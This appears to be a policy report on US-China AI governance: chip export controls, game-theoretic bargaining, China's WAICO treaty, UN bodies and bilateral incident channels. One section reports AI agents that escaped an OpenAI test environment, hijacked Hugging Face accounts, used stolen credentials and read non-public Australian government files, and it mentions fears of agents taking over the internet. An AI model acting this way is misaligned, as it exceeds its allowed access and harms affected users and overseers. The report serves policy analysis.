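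The rule requires suppliers to find out who a data centre's customers are. If the operator won't tell them, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. An international limit on compute would need much the same records of who is using which chips, but the United States is collecting them for use against China.

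American officials do not all agree on the policy. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets as a sign of a split between agencies. The law firm also notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. A court could therefore find that the rule exceeds the agency's authority, which would make the rule less useful as a bargaining chip.

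Chip controls do not stop a company from learning from a finished model. In distillation, developers ask a strong model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS.

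The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since distillation can be a common technique and still violate a company's terms of service. The dispute matters for a shared body because an agreement might require developers to let foreign experts examine their models. American companies that believe their rivals are already copying them will be reluctant to agree.

### Do the controls help or hinder a bargain?

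Amodei's essay makes the main argument that controls and cooperation go together. He warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and remote access. Yet he wrote that pacing AI globally would "require cooperation with China". On this view, a lead gives the United States time to slow down without falling behind and gives China a reason to negotiate. Bessent values the lead for a different reason, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An advantage held for that purpose is not obviously something to give up in negotiations.

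Beijing saw the essay as an attack. The state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to KPBS. If China expects the United States to use any agreement to keep it in second place, it has less reason to want one. The rule on overseas data centres was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and that timing would not have reassured Beijing.

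The stag hunt described earlier shows how both readings can be right. In that game, each side does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above two-thirds. If export controls cut China's payoff from racing alone from 3 to 2, its threshold would fall to one-half. But if they instead cut its payoff from mutual restraint from 4 to 3, because a halt would freeze China's disadvantage, racing would be at least as good for China however much it trusted the United States.

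If both payoffs fell by one point, the threshold would return to two-thirds, its level without the controls. But the controls would probably also make an all-out race worse for China. If that payoff fell from 2 to 1, China would need a trust level of only one-half. The controls therefore help if they reduce what China expects from racing by more than they reduce what it expects from an agreement.

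The model by Roussel and colleagues also supports each reading under different conditions. If the harm from a catastrophe is moderate, two evenly matched countries that trust each other can pause together, but a country far behind will keep racing. If the harm is greater, a large lead makes agreement easier, because both countries will then pause even without trust. Evenly matched countries that lack trust would pause only if the harm were greater still. A large American lead is therefore more useful for bargaining if China takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously.

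In either model, the United States could improve the odds by offering to relax the controls in return for limits it could check. That would make an agreement more valuable to China without making racing more attractive. The controls work mostly through licences, so an administration could relax some of them without new legislation. Permission to buy the H200 may not be worth much, because China has ordered few. Access to rented chips, which Chinese companies already use, might be worth more.

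But the United States hasn't publicly made such an offer. BIS tied the November rule to stopping evasion and did not mention any safety measure China could take to have it lifted. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. If China would face the same controls whether it raced or held back, the controls may slow it down, but they give it no reason to hold back.

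### The agent incidents and the American debate

The argument over pace intensified sharply after AI systems broke into outside networks in 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Investigators later found that agents had hijacked user accounts there as early as May, according to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*. The agents had also used one person's stolen credentials to open a file related to biology. In September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files.

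These incidents count against the idea that an American lead is the best defence. An American company's systems attacked Hugging Face, which defended itself partly with a Chinese model. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company used the model to fight off the agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express. The same lack of restrictions could also help an attacker.

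In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and warned that the company was "locked in a race to get there first". Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination across the industry, then cooperation between governments. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea of a slowdown. Arab News also lists Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the companies that called for one.

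Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council on 23 September, at a session that France convened and chaired. A European diplomat told Reuters beforehand that the session was mainly meant to draw attention to the practical risks of losing control of AI, as The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* reported. Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Altman called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

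Most of these proposals need a shared body only to exchange information and set standards, its two least demanding functions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio went further and called for licensing frontier AI. Kratsios's willingness to share best practices leaves some room for incident reports and perhaps voluntary test standards, but none for an international licensing authority.

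The two executives also had commercial interests. A shared standard could keep a careful company from losing business to a careless one, but it could also burden smaller competitors. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they first called for a slower pace. Altman told the Council that OpenAI did not believe it was trapped in a race and had slowed down on its own before. If that is right, part of the problem is within the companies' control. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but said that the risks were bigger than any one company.

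Trump did not change his mind about regulation, but in late September he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets.

Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. These controls are meant to stop models from entering outside systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027,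 and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

The planned controls relate directly to the summer's incidents, but much of the detail is missing. They will cover "critical areas", including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the statement as quoted at greater length in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that those areas are not yet fully defined.

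China could not rely on the Accord as evidence of American restraint. It doesn't limit how capable a model may become, the companies choose their own auditors, and the published commitments don't give foreign governments access to the audit results. But if the auditors develop a reliable way to check a company's controls, negotiators could later adopt the method for an international standard, and companies would already have some experience of outside scrutiny.

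Some Americans want much more. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Wang asked researchers to leave the "default path", which falls short of a ban. A future administration or Congress could move closer to supporting a pause, so the American position may be less fixed than Trump's speeches suggest. Beijing would also have to consider whether a limit accepted by one president would last under the next.

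### Views inside China

Disagreement is harder to see in China, where published comments come largely through state media and tend to support official policy, but officials do differ in emphasis. While the foreign ministry was calling for everyone to work together, a senior security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, as KPBS reported. Chinese authorities also worry about the technology itself. On 14 September they issued the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updated their classification of risks and recommended countermeasures.

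Global Times quotes two Chinese researchers who favour cooperation. Liu Gang, an economist who studies China's AI strategy, said the risks called for joint oversight by countries around the world, and that meaningful governance needed all the major technology powers. Chen Jing, of a research society on technology and strategy, agreed that no country could govern the risks alone, but stressed that many developing countries see AI as an opportunity as well as a threat. Liu's view fits more easily with a body centred on safety. A body that satisfied Chen would also have to give poorer countries access to the technology, which the United States may see as helping its competitors.

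Chinese companies have been less visible than American ones in this debate. Global Times wrote that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, were expected to brief the Security Council in September, but neither appears among the speakers named by The Korea Times. Such firms could support a cap on the largest training runs, because it could protect them from American rivals with far more computing power. They could still oppose a licensing system that covered their own products, because controls on releasing models could damage a business built on cheap and open ones.

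## Where do other countries stand, and which AI bodies exist?

Both the United States and China depend on other countries to build frontier AI. American companies design the leading chips, but a Taiwanese company makes them, using Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and mostly Korean memory. Chinese companies rent data centres abroad and still buy foreign chipmaking equipment. Other countries can therefore make a shared governance body easier or harder to run, depending on what they supply, withhold or report.

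### The chip suppliers

The Netherlands has the narrowest bottleneck because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China, and it also restricts sales of some older machines. ASML installs and services the extreme ultraviolet machines, so it knows where they are. The Netherlands could give a shared body a nearly complete list of the factories able to make the best chips, or could withhold spare parts from a country that broke the rules. The list would miss Chinese factories that have made fairly advanced chips with older equipment.

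Taiwan could offer even more useful information, since TSMC's order books show the buyers of almost every leading AI chip. But China claims Taiwan as its territory and the UN does not admit it, so a UN agency would struggle to include it. Trade diplomats solved a similar problem by letting Taiwan join the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China became a member.

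Japan supplies specialised chemicals and equipment for chipmaking, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Both countries have also tried to shape AI rules. Japan led the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to a shared set of voluntary safety commitments.

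These suppliers have less freedom than their market positions suggest. Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, as the Netherlands does through NATO and Taiwan does informally. The United States also claims authority over many foreign products that contain American technology. China is a large customer and can restrict exports of rare earths. The suppliers would find it much easier to enforce a limit that both powers had accepted than to impose one on either. Cutting off supplies also works slowly, because existing chips keep running.

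### Markets, money and meeting places

The European Union's main asset is a market where both American and Chinese developers want to sell. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates the sale and use of AI systems and applies directly in every member state, according to the Council of the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, as a last resort, order it off the market.

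That threshold is ten times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for all training. A European developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but may continue, whereas the draft treaty would forbid the training run. The Act also does little about models that never reach European customers, because it largely exempts development work before release. Europe could offer a shared body a tested set of rules for released models, and could bar companies that broke them from its market, but it has few means of stopping a secret project.

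Britain can offer expertise and a meeting place. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. In 2023 Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign the same declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. It holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and can put AI on the group's agenda. The G20 includes both powers, along with India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, but it works by consensus and has no permanent staff. Britain might therefore secure a joint statement or a working group on incident reporting, but it could not set up an inspectorate without both powers' agreement.

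France also hosted an AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. China and India signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. France could offer a shared body a site with plentiful nuclear electricity. But it might resist a licensing system that favoured larger companies, because it has its own leading developer, Mistral, and pressed for lighter rules on models like Mistral's when the EU was negotiating the AI Act.

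India hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi where the United States rejected global governance of AI. India has an enormous number of users and software engineers, and it competes with China to speak for developing countries. A body that included India could more plausibly claim to represent these countries. India's border dispute with China gives it reason to be wary of an organisation based in Shanghai.

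The Gulf states have money and cheap energy for data centres, but need American permission to buy the best chips. Washington had relaxed its chip curbs on the United Arab Emirates by July 2026, after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Emirates and Saudi Arabia could offer a governance body sites it could monitor, or they could host computing for companies trying to avoid a limit. As long as they depend on American licences, Washington has more influence over that choice than any new organisation would.

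Russia has few AI chips and no frontier model, but it has a large nuclear arsenal and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. It could veto any attempt to use the Council to enforce an AI agreement, as could Britain, France, the United States and China. If a superintelligence could disable nuclear forces, Russia would have as much to fear from it as China would. That gives Russia a reason to support limits on both the United States and China, though it would probably object to foreign inspectors at its own military sites.

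### What WAICO's members have agreed

WAICO, which China initiated, is the newest intergovernmental AI body. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) argues that such initiatives are part of a change in strategy. He writes that China's AI diplomacy used to concentrate on infrastructure and related technical standards, but now also aims to reshape global norms and institutions.

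Konstantinos Magliveras, who teaches international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed WAICO's founding agreement article by article. Article 2 commits WAICO to making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the gap in access and dealing with risks collectively. Under Article 3, it would match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, train people and encourage open-source development. It would also coordinate its members' development strategies, rules and technical standards. Its listed functions do not include inspecting laboratories or limiting training runs.

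Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. This makes it easier for governments with military secrets to join, but it leaves out the uses that rivals fear most. Many models have both civilian and military uses, so a member could keep a powerful model out of WAICO's discussions by calling it a military project.

The agreement creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies. It may also admit non-member states and international organisations as observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Observer status could let a government see how WAICO works before joining, or send officials to its meetings without ever accepting its obligations.

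Under Article 9, WAICO's member states pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of countries and an extra one for the least developed. WAICO can also take money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help pay for training that teaches foreign officials to use its products, if the Council sees no conflict with those purposes.

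A member may leave WAICO under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any contributions that have fallen due. WAICO imposes no limits, so the notice period mainly protects its budget. Such a period would matter a great deal in a treaty that limited training, because a year is longer than Chinese models' lag behind American ones, which most estimates put at six to nine months.

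### How many votes a decision takes

The Council looks for consensus first. If it can't reach it, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as at least two-thirds of all members attend. The following figures are rounded up to whole numbers.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum votes | Votes to pass if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
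| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The first row matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. The second row covers the 29 states that signed at the founding ceremony, and the third covers the 38 founding members that China counted in November. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough among 29 members, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. He also warns that a single vote could pass a decision in an organisation of three. That could happen only if one of two members present abstained and the Council, like the UN General Assembly, did not count abstentions.

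His broader concern about an early start is reasonable, because the first few members to ratify could write the rules of procedure, set the scale of contributions and approve applicants before most signatories had a vote. China would be one of those first members, though two others could outvote it.

The voting rule gives China one vote and no veto, which is fairer to small states than critics of Chinese influence might expect. It also makes WAICO unattractive to the United States. If the United States and ten allies joined, there would be 49 members, and a decision would need 33 votes if all members voted. The 38 existing members could therefore pass it even if all the newcomers objected. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by starting with only the two leading powers.

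### Who has joined, and who has stayed away

On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Serbia. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the AI conference that opened in the city the next day, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

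Eight more countries followed within about two weeks: Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Georgia and Dominica. SESEC calls these accessions, but Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which reproduces a Chinese notice, records them as signatures. A signature shows that a government intends to join, but does not bind it to pay contributions or follow Council decisions.

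Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee of China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the WAICO agreement. Three days later, according to Xinhua, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that there were 38 founding members, but he did not name the latest one. WAICO had a headquarters city and dozens of signatories by then, but the agreement had no legal force because it still needed two more ratifications.

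SESEC's list of 37 does not include the United States, any EU country, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. It also omits Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so Oman is the only Arab Gulf state on it. WAICO therefore lacks the countries that make almost all the world's leading AI chips and the machines needed to produce them, as well as the Gulf states with the most money to spend on data centres.

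Magliveras suggests that the EU will never be interested in the organisation because it already has its own binding AI rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since China, which started the organisation, also has binding AI rules. European governments are probably more concerned about who would lead it.

SESEC reports that a Chinese research centre estimates the 37 countries cover nearly half the world's land and people. China accounts for well over a third of those people and nearly all of the group's frontier AI. The other members are weak in technology, which gives them good reason to want help but would also make it hard for them to judge the standards that a much stronger partner proposes.

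### The case for and against WAICO

Supporters see WAICO as a way to meet poorer countries' immediate needs. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a defence of WAICO by a Chinese institute that promotes open-source technology. The institute argues that a few rich countries should not dictate global rules. It expects WAICO to coordinate how members classify the risks of large models, pay for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, and help them respond to cross-border AI attacks. Guterres made a similar argument in Shanghai, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

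The agreement is broad enough to permit most of this, but WAICO would have to set up the fund and the response system after the agreement came into force. The institute also thinks that the United States and China could jointly govern the most dangerous AI, such as models that help people make biological weapons. They would have to do so outside WAICO, since the United States is not a member.

The main American criticism is commercial. Shortly before WAICO's founding ceremony, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of China's approach to regulation would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and would raise costs for American companies. WAICO's role in matching supply with demand supports their argument, because China would be by far its largest supplier. The objection is weaker as an argument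 about safety, because a standard that helped Chinese exporters could still require useful testing. American companies have also tried to make their own products the world's default.

SESEC compares WAICO to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and leaves open whether its members will shape its standards or adopt Chinese ones. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries "being left behind in the AI race", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation* (2026). Countries may join for help with AI without taking China's side on export controls or loss of control over AI.

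WAICO's membership and functions suggest that it will do more to spread AI than to restrain it. That could help a later agreement on safety, because countries with little AI of their own have few reasons to comply with limits unless they get something in return. But China could promise them technology through WAICO without accepting any limits on its own laboratories.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

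Both leading powers belong to the UN, where the General Assembly set up two AI mechanisms on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts serving as individuals, assesses the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. Its report may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which, according to Xinhua, was to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 and receive the panel's annual report each time. Both bodies' mandates exclude military AI.

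The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for fair access to AI, respect for sovereignty and a full part in shaping the rules. Denmark spoke for the EU and emphasised shared knowledge and help for developing countries. Such broad support was possible partly because the resolution doesn't oblige any government to disclose a model, admit an inspector or follow the panel's advice.

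The consensus broke down when the Assembly chose the panel's experts. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In 2024 the Assembly had adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on help for developing countries. Both passed without a vote, and each country supported the other's resolution. So the American position changed after Trump returned to office, and it might change again under another president.

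Scientists from both the United States and China sit on the panel despite Washington's vote. They can agree on evidence even when their governments disagree about policy, and their reports could give negotiators a common description of the risks. But the panel has no right to see unreleased models, and American companies own nearly all of those at the frontier, so its knowledge of the latest systems will depend heavily on what those companies choose to reveal.

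At the first session of the Dialogue, in July 2026, the United States and China mostly repeated their existing positions. Washington argued that heavy regulation would hold back breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to a Reuters report carried by TNW. Magliveras points out that neither UN mechanism can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He thinks WAICO could fill that gap and influence the UN's work if its Council adopted binding principles. Those principles would not bind the United States, so they would be most useful as a draft for others to consider.

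### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, is a binding treaty on AI and human rights. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. The convention includes standards for transparency, documentation, risk management and oversight, and covers public authorities and companies acting for them, according to Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

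According to the Council of the EU, the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, in September 2024. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database lists an EU ratification on 15 May 2026, although Magliveras writes that nobody has ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe member states, and the EU doesn't count towards those three.

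China took no part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Council could invite China to join once the convention is in force, but China would be unlikely to accept commitments on democracy written by others. The United States signed under President Joe Biden but has not ratified it. Even if both joined, the convention would not limit how powerful a model either could build. Georgia has signed both this convention and the WAICO agreement, so governments don't have to treat the two as rival blocs.

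### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that study and test advanced AI, beginning with Britain and the United States in 2023. Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

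The institutes have tested the same models together, including in different languages, to find out why evaluators get different results. That work would help a shared body, because two governments can't agree on a safety threshold if their tests give different results on whether a model has crossed it. But the institutes generally rely on developers for access, and the network can't order a company to delay a release.

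China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not belong to the network. Admitting it would let scientists from both countries compare methods without a treaty. The obstacle is that a rival could learn how to improve its own models from some tests, such as those for hacking ability. Kenya belongs to the network and has signed the WAICO agreement, so it could pass non-sensitive methods between the two groups.

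### Which functions the existing bodies perform

The table sorts the five bodies by the four functions described at the start: exchanging information, setting standards, inspecting and licensing, and building AGI jointly.

| Body | Functions | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Information exchange and coordination of standards, once in force | Outside | First to ratify |
| UN scientific panel | Information exchange | Voted against its members' appointment; American scientists take part | Supports it; Chinese scientists take part |
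| UN Global Dialogue | Information exchange | Takes part but rejects global governance | Takes part |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding standards on human rights, once in force | Signed, not ratified | Outside |
| Network of safety institutes | Information exchange and shared testing methods | Member | Outside |

None of the five inspects or licenses frontier models, and none is building AGI. The two leading powers sit together only at the UN, in bodies that cannot set binding rules.

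The European Commission is the closest thing to a common regulator for American and Chinese developers, because it can evaluate both countries' models when they are sold in Europe. This power comes from Europe's control of its own market, so it did not require American or Chinese consent. But a company can avoid evaluation by not selling in Europe, and the Commission cannot inspect a training run in the United States or China if the resulting model never leaves the lab.

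## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and what could they do next?

The United States and China have made most of their progress on AI cooperation in direct talks, outside the existing international bodies. By early December 2026 they had agreed in writing that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and that they would open a line for reporting AI incidents. They had not agreed to limit any model, chip or training run. Trump has said that he and Xi will create "joint guardrails", but neither government has published any.

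### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not announce a second round before Biden left office.

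Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers only the decision to launch, so a computer could still detect a supposed attack, choose targets or advise a president who has minutes to respond. Neither side can check whether the other is complying. The United States had already adopted the same policy for its own forces in 2022, so it gave up nothing. China may have conceded a little more, since it had long resisted talks with Washington about nuclear arms.

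Trump's first summit with Xi in 2026, held in Beijing in mid-May, added nothing in writing on AI. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's account explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. The Next Web saw Trump's remarks as more a signal about procedure than a policy announcement.

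### The September agreement

On 24 September, just before his talks with Xi in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Within two days, both governments announced an agreement on AI.

The United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They planned to hold the next exchange by November and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China confirmed the channel but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up their work on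 military crisis communications.

The American and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the Americans had chosen, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The disagreement could cause trouble in a legal text. A duty to report "super intelligence incidents" could cover every serious AI accident or none so far, depending on which meaning of the term applied.

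A bigger problem is that nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition in the White House fact sheet and reported that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

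If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government website, as an OpenAI agent did with an Australian one in June, Beijing might take the intrusion for an American intelligence operation and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington could prevent that, but only if the company had noticed the problem and reported it. The channel between governments can therefore work no faster than the reporting each government requires of its own developers.

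To be useful, the channel would need a list of events that require notice, a deadline for giving it, and an office on each side that is always staffed. The notice would have to include the affected networks, whether the developer had stopped the system, and supporting evidence, because a government could otherwise pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Each government would also have to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

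Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Such exchanges would go beyond warning each other after something had gone wrong, but Bessent was describing an expectation, not a signed commitment.

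### What is in writing from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. American officials' statements in interviews and at a press conference are the source for most of the reported progress on AI.

| Reported outcome | Where it comes from | Published written record |
|---|---|---|
| An action plan for stable relations | Chinese account of the meeting | Yes, from China |
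| AI should always remain under human control | Chinese account, as Xi's own statement | Yes, from China |
| Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Bessent, on CNBC | None |
| At least minimal guardrails would be good | Trump, on NBC | None |
| The two leaders will create "joint guardrails" | Trump, at the White House | None |

Even the written record contains little. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records an agreement to draw up the action plan, but that plan concerns relations in general. The article reports that Xi called for human control of AI but does not give Trump's answer. The United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the summit in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, published in The Straits Times.

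Bessent's claim about military AI would be the most important of these outcomes if both governments confirmed it, because it would extend the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. In the interview, reported by AsiaOne, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target. The second might not, and a general could arguably satisfy it by approving a whole campaign and leaving machines to choose the targets.

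Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommended. He also thought there were too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. The American and Chinese militaries could work on such scenarios without revealing their weapons, and would then have something specific to put in writing.

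The US and Chinese leaders could produce a text when they wanted one. On the same day, they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

There is no published text of the "minimum guardrails" that some news sites reported as an agreement. The phrase comes from Trump's interview with NBC on 19 November. HuffPost Greece, crediting Reuters, reported him as saying that he and Xi thought it good to have guardrails, at least on a minimum basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. The next day he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts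 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Still, Trump's language had changed a good deal in the eight weeks since he wanted to leave AI where it was. But he hadn't given up the race. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thought that Washington wanted the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. If Cui is right, Beijing may agree to incident warnings, which leave its position unchanged, but refuse a limit on training.

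It is unclear whether the AI dialogue has formally met. The White House promised a "next" exchange by November, which implies an earlier one that it did not identify. The Korea Times took the promise to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that this meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Xinhua mentioned neither the dialogue nor the incident channel in its account of Shenzhen. A conversation between presidents may count as an exchange, but it is a poor substitute for a working session between people who test models.

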